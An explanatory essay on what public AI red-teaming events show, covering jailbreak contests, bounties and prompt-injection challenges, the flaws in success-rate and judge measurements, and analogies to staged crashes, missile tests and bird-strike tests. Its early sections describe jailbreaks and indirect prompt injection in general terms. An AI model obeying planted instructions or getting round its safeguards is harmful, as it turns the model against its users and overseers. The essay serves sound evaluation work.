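# What Public AI Red-Teaming Events Demonstrate and What They Establish

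## What a public red-teaming event is

Red teaming is testing a system by trying, as an adversary would, to make it fail or do harm. A public red-teaming event opens this testing to people outside the organisation that built the system, or announces and stages it for a public audience. The target is usually a large language model, which powers chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, or an AI agent, which is a language model that can also use software to read email, run code or make payments. Participants try to get the target to, for example, explain how to make a weapon, disclose a stranger's records or repeat a slander, and judges decide which attempts succeeded.

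### From war games to chatbots

The term "red teaming" comes from the military. In the Prussian war game of 1812, blue pieces stood for Prussia and red pieces for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). In simulations the RAND Corporation ran for the American government during the Cold War, the red team played the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency applied the idea to classified computer systems in the 1980s, and in the 1990s organisations hired specialist "tiger teams" to attack their defences. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed such exercises for AI. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) write in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that red teaming quickly became a normal step in bringing a model to market after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, although some critics dismiss it as "security theater".

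A successful attack on a language model is harder to recognise than a break-in to a computer network, because developers intend the model to answer almost any question and people disagree about which answers count as failures. Participants at a December 2024 workshop on AI testing, held by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, acknowledged that the field had no best practices for red teaming. Red teaming also differs from benchmark testing, in which a developer gives a model a fixed list of questions and grades the answers. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) compares benchmarks to running a program's existing tests, and red teaming to finding bugs and writing new tests for them.

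### How a model comes to refuse

A developer first trains a language model on a vast body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the next word well. This stage does not teach the model to refuse requests. The developer then trains it on example prompts with suitable replies. Next, people rate the model's answers, and further training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. If the raters prefer a refusal to a recipe for nerve gas, the model learns to refuse such requests. Because refusal is a learned tendency, the model may fail to refuse a harmful request that is unlike anything in its training.

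Developers reinforce this tendency with adversarial training, in which they collect inputs that have fooled the model and train it to refuse those too. They also add filters, which are separate programs that check what the user sends and what the model writes, and can block either. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that the company trained from written rules. The rules allow recipes for mustard, for example, but forbid recipes for mustard gas. A safeguard is any training, filter or rule meant to stop a model from producing harmful output. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and a universal jailbreak is a single method that works across many forbidden questions.

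Agents are also vulnerable to indirect prompt injection. The attacker plants instructions in a web page, document or email that the agent will read while working, and hopes the agent will follow them. The victim may be the user the agent is serving.

Safeguards have improved but still fail. Against 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, Anthropic's filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) described success rates as falling but still relatively high, because developers need examples of a failure before they can train against it and attackers keep finding new ones. Safeguards also differ widely between companies. When the research organisation FAR.AI tested models on weapons and hacking for its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), some systems resisted the families of jailbreak it tried and others had numerous vulnerabilities. Stronger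 safeguards can also make a model less useful. A model that refused everything would defeat every red team but be useless, and an early version of Anthropic's filters refused too many harmless questions to be practical.

### How judges score an attempt

A participant sends the target an input to try to achieve a forbidden goal, the target responds, and a judge, either a person or another AI model, marks the response as a success or a failure. The attack success rate is the share of attempts marked as successful.

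The success rate of attacks depends on what counts as an attempt. In the contest behind *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), participants could try an attack several times before submitting it. They held 271,588 chats and made 67,634 submissions, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate was 3.2% if each chat counts as an attempt, or 12.8% if only submissions count.

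Repeated tries can raise the measured success rate much further. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an input that fails nine times may work on the tenth. If a single try succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is $1-(1-p)^K$. With $p$ at 1% and 392 tries, that chance is 98%. These numbers come from Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, who found the problem in published work. Huang and colleagues reported an 89% success rate for their own method and 31% for a rival, but they used the best of 392 responses for their own method and a single response for the rival.

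Judges also make mistakes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels. On 330 responses that contained no outright refusals, the judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark matched the human labels 85.5% of the time, but more than a third of the responses it marked as successful jailbreaks were failures according to those labels. The most accurate judge wrongly marked 3.9% of the failures as successful. Human labels are an uncertain standard too, since they often come from very few people. For the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), nine reviewers labelled the same 40 responses to measure their agreement, and one person labelled the other 819.

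### Three formats

A red-teaming event open to the general public does not require expertise. At the 2023 challenge at the hacker convention DEF CON, about 2,200 people competed for points on a leaderboard, according to CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*. In late 2024, the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and NIST, the American standards agency, held a virtual event open to all US residents, and 457 people enrolled to attack three language models. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes this event and a Singaporean challenge that tested for cultural and linguistic bias across nine countries. The targets in these exercises were models already in public use. The organisers cared more about attracting many kinds of people than about skill, partly because they wanted to involve the public in AI governance. They published their findings and the lessons they drew about running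 such events.

Prize contests use money to attract skilled attackers. The security company Gray Swan runs a recurring series on an online platform it designed for a worldwide community of security researchers, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). In the contest that produced the 271,588 chats, 464 participants attacked 13 models whose names the organisers had hidden. The prizes reward quantity. In its agent challenge with the UK AI Security Institute, Gray Swan ranked contestants by their number of unique breaks and then by speed, so a serious break counted the same as a trivial one. Five people tied at 924 breaks, and speed alone decided who won $2,000 and who won $1,000.

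Gray Swan and its partners publish success rates and research papers, and NIST helped analyse the 13-model contest. The organisers write the scenarios in these contests to resemble real work. A three-week bounty in late 2026 is closer to ordinary use because it targets agents in software that companies ship. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calls it the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge to date, but that praise comes from Reflection, a developer that co-sponsored the bounty.

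In a developer's challenge, a company invites outsiders to break one of its own safeguards, typically with a short list of forbidden questions and a large prize for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic ran one on the open web for a week in February 2025, asking people to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons past its new filters. The challenge drew 339 participants, and Anthropic paid $55,000 to four of them and published the results. Participants attacked a trial system whose filters Anthropic had not yet put into its products. Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week, whereas in normal service it could have fixed a flaw once somebody found it. It has since set up a continuing bounty that covers its deployed systems.

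OpenAI keeps its challenge more private. In April 2026, the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* offered $25,000 for a single jailbreak that worked on all five of its biology questions. It admitted only vetted applicants and placed every prompt, answer and finding under a non-disclosure agreement. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent, kept it private and doubled the prize. The announcement is public, but outsiders learn how the attacks went only if OpenAI discloses this.

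### Four claims

People draw four claims from these events. They run from the weakest to the strongest:

1. This failure can happen.
2. Failures of this kind are common.
3. Model A is safer than model B.
4. This model is safe enough to use.

One successful attack shows that a failure can happen, provided that it was judged correctly and the record identifies the target model, meaning the exact version and set-up that participants attacked. This holds however skilled or unusual the attacker was, and however many others failed. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof", and their criticism of success rates does not apply to it.

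Showing that failures are common requires a rate of something that matters outside the event. Red-teaming events don't sample ordinary use, because organisers choose the forbidden tasks and participants come to break the model. Sometimes the tasks are barely harmful. Chu and colleagues had reported that jailbreaks in the category of political activities succeeded more than 80% of the time against two OpenAI models. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts in that category against OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly violate the policy for only one of them. Seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed.

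An artificial test can still support a comparison between two models if it is artificial in the same way for both. The goals, the number of tries and the attackers' skill must be the same, and the judge must make each kind of error at the same rate on both models. The last condition is easy to miss because a judge can have the same overall accuracy on both models without meeting it. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two equally safe models, where exactly half of all attacks succeed against each, and a judge who is right 80% of the time on both. The judge could still report success rates of 46% for the first model and 60% for the second, which would make the first look much safer. This happens if the judge recognizes 76% of successful attacks on the first model and counts 16% of failed ones as successes, while the figures for the second model are 90% and 30%.

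The claim that a model is safe enough to use goes furthest beyond the data. It concerns the version that ordinary users have, which may differ from the target model, and it covers kinds of failure that nobody tried to cause. It also requires somebody to decide how much harm is acceptable in return for the model's benefits. As CSET points out, red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does, and its results are a "snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions". FAR.AI has tried to define a small part of "safe enough" with a minimum standard, under which developers should deploy reasonable safeguards against a designated set of readily accessible jailbreaks. Several leading models did not meet it in August 2026, and a model that did would still be untested against everything outside the set.

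In an invented example, a bank plans to launch a chatbot that must never reveal one customer's balance to another. It invites 400 people to attack the chatbot, and in 20,000 attempts they extract a balance twice. The two transcripts show that the failure can happen. The bank's press office instead emphasizes that the chatbot withstood 99.99% of attempts, and concludes that it is safe to launch.

If the chatbot faces 50,000 such attempts a month after launch, then at the event's rate it will leak five balances a month. Whether that is few enough depends on how much a leak harms a customer and how often the bank's telephone staff make the same mistake, and the event measured neither. The rate may also change. If both successes came from one method that works every time, and its finder posts it online, most of the next month's 50,000 attempts could succeed. If the bank adds a filter that blocks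 the method before launch, perhaps none will. Two successes in 20,000 attempts are compatible with all of these outcomes, so they don't establish whether the chatbot is safe enough to use.

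## Staged crashes and the difference between a demonstration and an experiment

A test had found almost nothing wrong, and the bank's press office offered it as proof of safety. Public bodies did much the same in 1984. Britain's electricity board ran a train into a nuclear fuel container to show that the container was safe, and two American agencies crashed an airliner to show that a fuel additive could prevent fires. The container survived, but the airliner burned. The sociologist Harry Collins based his account of public testing on these two crashes.

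### A train hits a fuel flask

The Central Electricity Generating Board sent spent fuel from its nuclear power stations by rail to Sellafield for reprocessing, in heavy steel flasks. International rules required each flask design to withstand a nine-metre drop onto a target that does not give way, a one-metre drop onto a steel bar, half an hour in a fire at 800°C and eight hours under 15 metres of water. The rules allowed the Board to show this with scale models, but critics replied that a full-size flask might behave differently, according to The Railway Magazine's *When British Railways deliberately crashed a train*. The Board therefore included full-size tests in a four-year, £4 million programme, and in March 1984 it dropped a full-size flask nine metres in public. "People still didn't believe this was safe," the museum curator Andrew McLean recalls in an interview with Learn, in *Britain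 Deliberately Crashed a Train Into a Nuclear Flask at 100 MPH*.

On 17 July the Board staged Operation Smash Hit on a test track in Leicestershire. The flask weighed 48 tonnes and held water, with steel bars in place of fuel. Engineers laid it on its side across the track in a derailed wagon, so the train would strike the joint between lid and body, the flask's weakest point. They raised the pressure inside to 100 pounds per square inch, several times the normal level. A driverless 140-tonne locomotive pulling three coaches accelerated over eight miles and hit the flask at 100 miles per hour. More than 300 reporters and photographers and seven television crews attended. The Board had timed the impact for the television news, but protesters broke through the fence and delayed it by about nine minutes.

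The collision wrecked the locomotive. It gouged the flask's lid, and the flask lost between 0.2 and 0.3 pounds per square inch of pressure. Tso, Vince and Young (2007), in *Smash Hit! Magnox Lesson for Today*, note that the gauge could barely register such a small change. If the loss was real, about half a litre of water had escaped. Sir Walter Marshall, the Board's chairman, told the cameras that the public had refused to take the experts' word and had wanted to see it done. He said of anyone who still doubted that "they're not going to be convinced by anything". Collins and Pinch (2002), in *Crash!*, interpret Marshall as claiming that the test had shown nuclear fuel flasks to be safe.

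Critics objected to the Board's choice of flask and to the type of accident. The Board's own papers partly support the first objection. The Board used a new flask of the latest design, forged from a single block of steel to avoid welds, which it was then introducing to replace its original flasks. It did not take one from service because the workshops that prepared the flask had no licence for radioactive material. But the crash was direct evidence only about the new design. Applying the result to older flasks required a similarity judgement, a decision that a test resembles real use closely enough for its result to apply there too.

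The type of accident matters more, because the crash looked far worse than the nine-metre drop but was gentler on the flask. A flask that falls nine metres lands at only about 30 miles per hour, but the target does not yield, so the flask stops almost at once. A locomotive crumples and pushes the flask along with it. The peak acceleration was 164 times gravity in the drop and 49 times gravity in the crash. Even counting the wagon that moved with the flask, for a total mass of 61 tonnes, the peak force in the crash was about 29 meganewtons, compared with 75 in the drop. Engineers had expected the difference. The technical data in the Central Electricity Generating Board's *Nuclear Fuel Flask Train Crash* (1984), prepared for the day, predicted a peak force about half that of the drop. Television viewers could not have guessed this from the pictures, because the crumpling that reduced the force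 on the flask also made the crash look more impressive.

The crash did not test other kinds of accident. The Board's engineers had surveyed the routes and listed rock outcrops, tunnel mouths and bridges up to 50 metres high among the hazards. They estimated from accident records that a collision as severe as the staged one would happen once in 75,000 years, and the crash could neither confirm nor refute that figure. Nor did it test Greenpeace's argument that the international standards, including the half-hour fire, do not reflect real accidents at sea or in tunnels. A transport minister sided with the Board in a parliamentary answer in Hansard (1988), citing Sir Frank Layfield's view, from the Sizewell inquiry, that nobody had effectively challenged the adequacy of the international tests. Layfield was defending the drop and fire tests in the regulations, and his defence did not depend on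 the crash.

### An airliner misses its mark

When an aircraft's fuel tanks tear open in a crash, the escaping kerosene can form a mist that catches fire easily. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, wanted to require airlines to use kerosene containing FM-9, an additive that suppressed the mist. The additive had worked in small-scale tests on the ground. But treated fuel could clog an engine's filters, so each engine needed a device called a degrader to turn the fuel back into nearly ordinary kerosene just before the engine burned it.

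The FAA and NASA spent more than four years preparing the Controlled Impact Demonstration. They wanted a crash that passengers could survive, because preventing a fire only helps people who survive the impact. Planners reviewed 933 accidents, found 175 that met their definition of survivable, and used these to design the impact. A pilot on the ground would land an old Boeing 720 on a dry lakebed in California with its wheels up and its wings level. Steel blades fixed in the ground would slit the fuel tanks but leave the cabin intact. The aircraft would then slide through a row of landing lights, which would provide a realistic ignition source.

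After 14 test flights and 69 practice approaches, the organisers loosened some limits on the landing because the pilot found them hard to meet. On 1 December 1984 the aircraft drifted to the right of its path during the last few hundred feet. The pilot tried to steer it back, and it was still rolling from side to side when it struck the ground. The figures in the table come mainly from the Federal Aviation Administration's *Full-Scale Transport Controlled Impact Demonstration Program* (1987). The account of the roll comes from *Impact data from a transport aircraft during a controlled impact demonstration*.

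| | Planned, with the loosened limits | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of descent | 15 to 20 feet per second | 17.3 or 18.5, depending on the instrument |
| Speed | 145 to 155 knots | 149 or 151.5, depending on the instrument |
| Distance short of the target | At most 125 feet | 281 feet for the fuselage, 410 for the left wing |
| Distance from the centreline | At most 15 feet | 34 feet |
| Heading | Within 1 degree | 13 degrees to the left |
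| Roll | Within 1 degree | 13 degrees |
| First part to touch | Fuselage, with wings level | Left outboard engine |
| What the blades cut | Fuel tanks | An engine, a fuel tank and the fuselage |

Speed and rate of descent were close to plan, but the angle was wrong, and the aircraft slid half sideways into the blades. One blade cut into the inner engine on the right wing, stopped it within a third of a turn and severed its fuel, oil and hydraulic lines. Fire broke out a tenth of a second later. Some of the first fuel to burn had already passed through the degrader, so it had lost most of the additive's protection. The right wing then broke and poured treated fuel onto the flames, while other blades opened the fuselage and let burning fuel in under the cabin. Firefighters needed more than an hour to put the fire out completely.

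Proponents argued that without the additive the fire would have been hotter and more destructive. They had some evidence, since the flames around the fuselage died down within nine seconds and the paint and markings on the outside were still plainly visible. In its report, the FAA credited the additive with "limited, although still significant, protection" and blamed the later cabin fire on fuel that had come in through the holes. NASA had run the crash with the FAA and had the same films, but its fact sheet *Controlled Impact Demonstration* (2009) concludes that the treated fuel reduced neither the spread nor the intensity of the fire.

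The crash ended the proposed rule. The organisers' first aim had been to show that treated fuel prevents large fireballs, and the film showed a large fireball. Viewers could see a benefit only by imagining a worse fire with ordinary kerosene, and nobody had crashed a second Boeing carrying it for comparison. The FAA planned to recreate the impact in laboratory and field tests, and to count how many past survivable accidents had resembled it. This was a sensible way to find out whether the additive had helped, but it would take time. Meanwhile, a regulator that wanted to put a new fuel and new engine equipment into airliners had to defend both despite pictures of a burning aeroplane. Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, observe that political decisions move faster than scientific agreement, and the fate of the additive fits that pattern.

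### Collins on testing in public

Collins compared the two crashes in *Public Experiments and Displays of Virtuosity* (1988). His argument starts with disputes between scientists. Suppose one laboratory reports an effect and a second looks for it and finds nothing. Either the effect does not exist or the second laboratory did the work badly. To decide which, other scientists must judge the quality of the work, but the most obvious sign of good work is the right result, which is what is in dispute. Written instructions do not settle the matter, because much of an experimenter's skill is tacit. Collins calls this circle the experimenter's regress, and in Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* he says that the argument "can go on forever". In practice it usually ends when the "core-set", the small group of researchers who work on the question, agrees.

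Members of the core-set know how many judgements went into a result, so they tend to be less sure of it than people who only hear about it. Collins sums this up as "distance lends enchantment". This makes public testing paradoxical. Watching a test seems to bring people closer to the science, which ought to make them less certain. Yet organisers invite the public to watch so that people will become more certain, and they often succeed.

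Collins resolves the paradox by asking what the audience sees. Viewers of Operation Smash Hit saw a train hit a flask, but did not see the engineers choose the flask, interpret a gauge at the limit of its accuracy or compare the crash with the drop. They also did not see the more than one hundred tests on models and components that Blythe, Hart and colleagues, who worked on the programme, describe as leading up to the crash. The viewers were as far from the engineering as before, but now felt they had checked the matter with their own eyes.

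They had watched what Collins would call a demonstration, a trial arranged to show an audience something its organisers already believe they know. An experiment, by contrast, has an uncertain outcome, and its meaning needs expert interpretation. A chemistry teacher who drops sodium into water in front of a class is giving a demonstration. If nothing happens, the teacher will suspect the sample rather than the chemistry. Collins also writes of displays of virtuosity, in which performers show off their mastery. An aerobatic pilot, for example, shows what a skilled person can do with a well-prepared aircraft on a clear day, which is poor evidence about the safety of an ordinary flight.

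Demonstrations and experiments are both legitimate, but Collins calls a public experiment pathological when it blurs the two, leaving people who can't interpret a trial believing they have judged it for themselves. Operation Smash Hit blurred them even though its organiser, the Central Electricity Generating Board, openly described the crash in its brochure as "not essentially a scientific or engineering exercise" and as a dramatic demonstration of the Board's confidence. The Railway Magazine still called the crash "a serious scientific experiment", and Marshall spoke as if the result should settle the question for any reasonable person.

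The aircraft crash had the opposite problem. Its organisers called it a demonstration, but they could not control the landing and did not know how the fuel would behave. To explain the fire, specialists had to work out which fuel had burned, where it had come from and how the air had moved around the broken engine. By then the public had seen a fireball and concluded that the fuel had failed.

### How much the two crashes could teach

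Collins's distinction is a little too neat, because it depends on what the organisers believe, and one event can have several purposes. The Board's engineers fitted the flask with accelerometers, strain gauges and recorders so that they could compare the regulatory drop with a realistic collision at full size. The measurements showed that the drop was harsher. For the engineers the crash was partly an experiment, though the Board conceded that it had only confirmed the predictions from models, at much greater expense.

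A demonstration can also inform its audience when its organisers learn nothing from it. Anyone who suspected that models overestimated the flasks' strength had reason to reconsider after the crash, since a flask much weaker than predicted might have burst on live television. How far they should have changed their minds depends on how likely a weak flask was to fail in that crash. The crash was weaker evidence than it looked, because the flask was the one the Board had dropped in March, with a new lid, and it had already survived a force more than twice as great.

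Garside, in *Operation Smash Hit!*, a post for the National Railway Museum, writes that the crash mostly silenced the critics, while Learn notes that opponents still fight nuclear power. Neither gives a survey of opinion, so it is hard to say how many people were persuaded. The crash has certainly lasted as an advertisement. In 2020 the American Nuclear Society's *A look back at 1984 U.K. spent fuel flask test* still repeated the verdict that it was a "smashing" success. Collins thinks that distance in time has the same effect as distance from the laboratory, and the story has indeed become simpler with age. The short retellings give the train's speed and the pressure lost but leave out the comparison with the drop.

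It is harder to say whether the aircraft crash was a fair test. *Full-Scale Transport controlled Impact Demonstration* (Hayduk, 1986) reports a general view that the crash was much more severe than planned and unrepresentative of the survivable crashes in which the additive would help. The organisers had written down their limits before the flight and the aircraft plainly missed them, so this view was more than an excuse made up afterwards. But pilots in real emergencies also land crooked, and both agencies concluded that the crash was survivable, so it was the kind of accident they had set out to study. If the aircraft had landed straight and not burned, sceptics could fairly have complained that the planners had chosen a landing to suit the fuel.

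The crash did establish that an aircraft with treated fuel can suffer a large fire in a survivable accident. That is the weakest of the four claims in the previous section, and it holds regardless of how badly the landing went. But the FAA needed to know how often the additive would prevent a fire or make one less deadly. It could not have learned that from a single crash with no untreated aircraft for comparison, even if the landing had been perfect.

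The seats made a better experiment than the fuel. Technicians had fitted alternate rows with fire-resistant layers under the fabric, so that protected and ordinary seats would face the same fire. Where enough was left to compare, the foam in the ordinary seats had melted from the headrests, while the protected foam was still firm. The bad landing affected both kinds of seat equally, so the comparison still held. The FAA had already made the layers compulsory on 26 November, five days before the crash, so this evidence came too late to prompt the rule.

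### What to ask of a staged test

Someone judging a public attack on an AI model can ask the organisers the questions that the two crashes raise, ideally before the attack begins.

One way to tell whether a red-teaming event is an experiment is to ask what its organizers would do if the result went against them. The event is at least partly an experiment if the developer is prepared to delay a launch when participants break its safeguard, but it is a demonstration if the launch will go ahead whatever happens. The audience should know when they are watching a demonstration.

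Another question is why the organisers chose this target and this kind of attack. In Anthropic's challenge of February 2025, as in the Board's crash, the target was not the version in use. Participants attacked filters that the company had not yet added to its products. There may be a good reason to test a new version, as there was with the flask, but applying the result to the version people use requires further argument. Readers also need to compare the attack with others the target has faced, because a room full of hackers may be easier to withstand than an automated test running overnight, even though it is more interesting to watch.

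Organisers should also decide in advance what would make them discard a result. The Board's engineers placed magnets in the track to stop the train before impact if it was too slow or caught fire. At a red-teaming event, the equivalent fault might be a filter that stops working halfway through, or a judge that counts refusals as successes. If organisers discover such a fault only after an embarrassing result, outsiders will find it hard to tell a real fault from an excuse.

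Finally, the event should include a comparison. Participants could attack the old safeguard and the new one in random order without knowing which was which, much as the staged crash tested two kinds of seat in one cabin. The organisers would then learn whether the new safeguard was harder for those people to break, even if the event was as unlike ordinary use as the crash was unlike an ordinary landing.

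## Missile trials, engine tests and how a test stands in for real use

Organisers can compare two safeguards fairly even at an artificial event, but people usually want to know how one system will perform in real use. They must then decide whether the test conditions were close enough to those of real use.

The sociologist Trevor Pinch wrote about this decision in *Testing – One, Two, Three … Testing!* (1993). His title comes from the sound check before a speech. If a technician's words carry across the empty hall, the technician concludes that the speaker's will carry across the full one. Pinch calls this step projection. It depends on a similarity judgement, which the test cannot supply, since any two situations are alike in some ways and different in others. The microphone and the hall will be the same in the evening, but the audience will absorb some of the sound and the speaker may mumble,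 so somebody has to decide which of these differences matter.

The day before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets warned that cold might stop the rubber seals from working. The forecast was below freezing, and the worst leak so far had come on the coldest launch, at 53°F. Managers answered that a seal had also leaked at 75°F, so temperature did not explain the damage. Both sides cited the same flights but disagreed about whether those flights resembled the planned launch. The managers prevailed, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

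More careful testing reduces this difficulty but cannot remove it, as John Downer argues in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (2019). Endless conditions might affect a result, and testers can control only some of them, so they may leave out one that matters because they never thought of it. Downer's example is a bacterium that a German company altered in the 1990s to turn farm waste into alcohol. Early safety tests used sterile soil. When researchers in Oregon put the bacterium into living soil with wheat, the plants died within two weeks. People still dispute how close anyone came to releasing it, and the lead researcher withdrew her claim that the American regulator had approved field trials. But repeating the tests in sterile soil could not have revealed the harm.

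### Missiles that never flew north

Nobody could try out a nuclear missile in a nuclear war. In "From Kwajalein to Armageddon?" (1989) and *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied how Americans came to believe or doubt the official figures for missile accuracy.

The Air Force fired its test missiles from California at the lagoon of Kwajalein, an atoll in the Marshall Islands more than 4,000 miles away. It measured their accuracy by the circular error probable, the radius of the circle around the target within which half the warheads should land. Small changes in this figure mattered because a Soviet missile silo could survive a near miss. By a common approximation, a warhead's effectiveness against a silo is proportional to $Y^{2/3}/C^2$, where $Y$ is its explosive yield and $C$ is the circular error probable. Halving the error therefore increases effectiveness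 as much as multiplying the yield by eight.

In a war the missiles would have flown north over the Arctic. They steered by inertial guidance, in which onboard instruments measure acceleration and a computer uses it to calculate speed and position. The instruments cannot sense gravity, so the computer relies on a model of the Earth's gravity, which varies slightly from place to place. The Air Force knew the Pacific test route well and could correct for errors it saw there. Critics suspected that errors in the model along the polar route would push every warhead in the same direction. If the warheads fell within 200 metres of one another but the whole cluster lay 400 metres from the target silo, the Pacific tests would not have revealed the error.

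Preparation for a test also differed from wartime conditions. The Air Force took a missile out of an operational silo, shipped it to California, replaced the nuclear warhead with instruments and launched it on a chosen day. In a war, crews would have launched hundreds of missiles within minutes, perhaps while nuclear weapons exploded nearby, and those missiles would have stood in their silos for months. The Air Force chose the test missile at random, which prevented it from picking its best one, but technicians still handled the missile before the launch. In 1974 the Air Force proposed firing unarmed missiles from Montana across the western states to the Pacific, but Congress refused to pay for it.

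The people who attacked the accuracy figures wanted different things. Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president in 1964, preferred bombers and made the missiles' unreliability a campaign issue, according to a blog post, *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007). *Reading Response* (Loukissas, 2006) quotes MacKenzie's list of other causes that people used the same doubts to support. Some wanted ground stations to steer missiles by radio, and others wanted larger warheads, which would make up for a miss. Opponents of the MX, a large new missile, also cited the doubts. The government wanted the MX partly because it feared that Soviet missiles could destroy the existing ones in their silos. If no one could predict accuracy in a real war, Soviet planners could not count on hitting those silos.

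Defenders of the figures replied that satellites had measured gravity along the polar route, that gravity caused only a small part of the total error, and that similar guidance systems had worked on flights in other directions. These were good answers about gravity, which scientists can measure without launching a missile, but they did not show how the missiles would perform in a mass launch under attack, which nobody could rehearse.

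MacKenzie wrote that logic and reality are not enough to explain why people accept most test results as fact, in a passage quoted in *Put to the Test* (Marres and Stark, 2020). In his view, qualified practitioners settle by convention what counts as adequate testing, and outsiders who care enough can always reopen the question. He did not conclude that the missiles were inaccurate.

He also noticed a pattern in who doubted the figures, which he later set out in *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998). The engineers who produce an accuracy figure are unsure of it because they know the assumptions behind it. The officers and officials who use the figure and are committed to the programme are the most confident. People who oppose the programme or favour a rival one are the least confident. A graph of uncertainty against distance from the work therefore dips at the users, between the engineers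 and the opponents. Collins's idea that science looks more certain from a distance explains the users' confidence but not the opponents' doubt, since the opponents are just as far from the laboratory.

Some evidence supports the pattern. Downer (2017) notes in *The Aviation Paradox* that engineers who tested American missiles privately doubted that the results would carry over to a war. Nuclear bomb designers told MacKenzie much the same about their own field, stressing how much they relied on human judgement. In *Knowing Machines* (1996), he allows that they may have had their own reasons for saying so. For instance, a designer who wants permission for more tests gains by sounding unsure. The 2007 blog post fairly criticises the graph for mixing two things on its horizontal axis, since makers and users differ in how much they know, but users and opponents differ mainly in their politics.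 The trough is best read as a warning about the users, who include most of the people who decide whether to buy or approve something.

### One warhead and one balloon

Even real use may fail to settle an argument about a weapon. In the Gulf War of 1991, American Patriot missiles defended Saudi Arabia and Israel against Iraqi Scuds, and the Patriot's supporters and critics drew opposite conclusions from the same fighting. On 25 February, a Patriot battery failed to fire at a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran. Its software represented time with an error of 0.0001%, MacKenzie writes. The error grew the longer the system stayed on, so short tests would have missed the fault. This battery had been running for about 100 hours, much longer than its designers had expected. The corrected software arrived the day after the attack.

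The Pentagon then tested a more ambitious defence against long-range missiles. In each test, it launched a dummy warhead from California and an interceptor from Kwajalein to hit it in space. On 2 October 1999 the interceptor hit. On 18 January 2000 it missed because a blocked cooling line had disabled its heat sensors in the last seconds. On 8 July the part meant to seek out the warhead never separated from its rocket.

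Each target carried a single decoy, a balloon that looked larger and brighter to the sensors than the warhead did. Two earlier flights, in which the sensors only observed the targets, had carried nine decoys. In 2000, Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, accused the Pentagon of simplifying the tests because the interceptor could not tell a warhead from a well-made decoy. Other critics pointed out that an enemy would try to make its decoys and warheads look alike. They added that in October the interceptor had drifted off course, and the bright balloon had helped it find the right part of the sky. They also objected to a beacon on the target that helped the interceptor reach the area.

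The Pentagon replied that engineers test a new system in easy conditions first and add difficulties later. It also said that a country with its first few long-range missiles would have only simple decoys, and that the beacon played no part in the final approach. The first point is sound engineering. A blocked pipe would have ruined the January test with one decoy or with nine, and it was cheaper to discover the blockage in a simple test. But because the conditions were easy, the October hit showed only that the interceptor could strike a target whose appearance its designers knew in advance. The two misses were easier to interpret, because a system that fails in easy conditions will probably do no better in hard ones until it is repaired.

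By 2013 Dodge, a supporter of missile defence, was calling it "a proven technology" in *Missile Defenses*, citing repeated tests, although she also argued that failed tests were valuable. American policy at the time required defences to be both proven and adaptable. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses* argues that even extensive field testing cannot make them trustworthy enough, since a single nuclear bomb getting through would be a catastrophe. The two requirements also conflict, because an adaptable defence must cope with unexpected threats, and nobody can plan a test for those.

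### Birds in jet engines

Engine testers have an easier job because birds do not try to defeat engines. Before the FAA approves a new engine design, engineers fix an engine to an outdoor stand, run it at the power used for climbing and fire dead birds into it from a compressed-air cannon. *Epistemological Chicken* (Downer, 2009) describes three versions of the test. The first uses a single four-pound bird, or an eight-pound bird for very large engines. The engine may be ruined, but it must not catch fire, throw pieces of blade through its casing or become impossible to shut down. The other two tests fire several birds in quick succession, either eight of one and a half pounds or sixteen of three ounces. Afterwards, the engine must keep running for five minutes and lose no more than a quarter of its power.

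The rules specify the weight of the birds but not the species. Testers often use chickens, which are cheap and easy to get but which aircraft rarely hit. The chickens stand in for gulls and ducks of the same weight, whose bodies have a different shape and density. When a cormorant badly damaged an American Airlines engine in 2004, the airline's spokesperson said that a cormorant is "chunkier, meatier and has more bones" than some other birds. Engineers have found that small changes in density affect the damage.

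Real flocks can also be much larger than the test's sixteen small birds. One airliner left 430 dead starlings on a runway in Dallas, and another left more than 200 dead gulls at Daytona Beach. Birds in a real flock arrive irregularly, while the cannon fires its birds one after another.

In 2007 the FAA added requirements for flocking birds heavier than two and a half pounds, which earlier rules had not specifically addressed, according to an FAA notice (2013). The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, wanted the test to represent the worst case, with the engine at full take-off thrust, and pointed out that some flocking birds weigh more than eight pounds. The FAA refused because the rule was meant to control how often aircraft worldwide would crash after losing power in several engines. Fifteen months after the rule was adopted, Canada geese stopped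 both engines of US Airways Flight 1549, whose design was older than the rule, and the pilots landed it on the Hudson River. Everyone survived. The FAA could still defend its choice, since a rule that aims for a low overall crash rate allows for a rare disaster. The Board wanted assurance about the worst case, and no single test could have provided both kinds of assurance.

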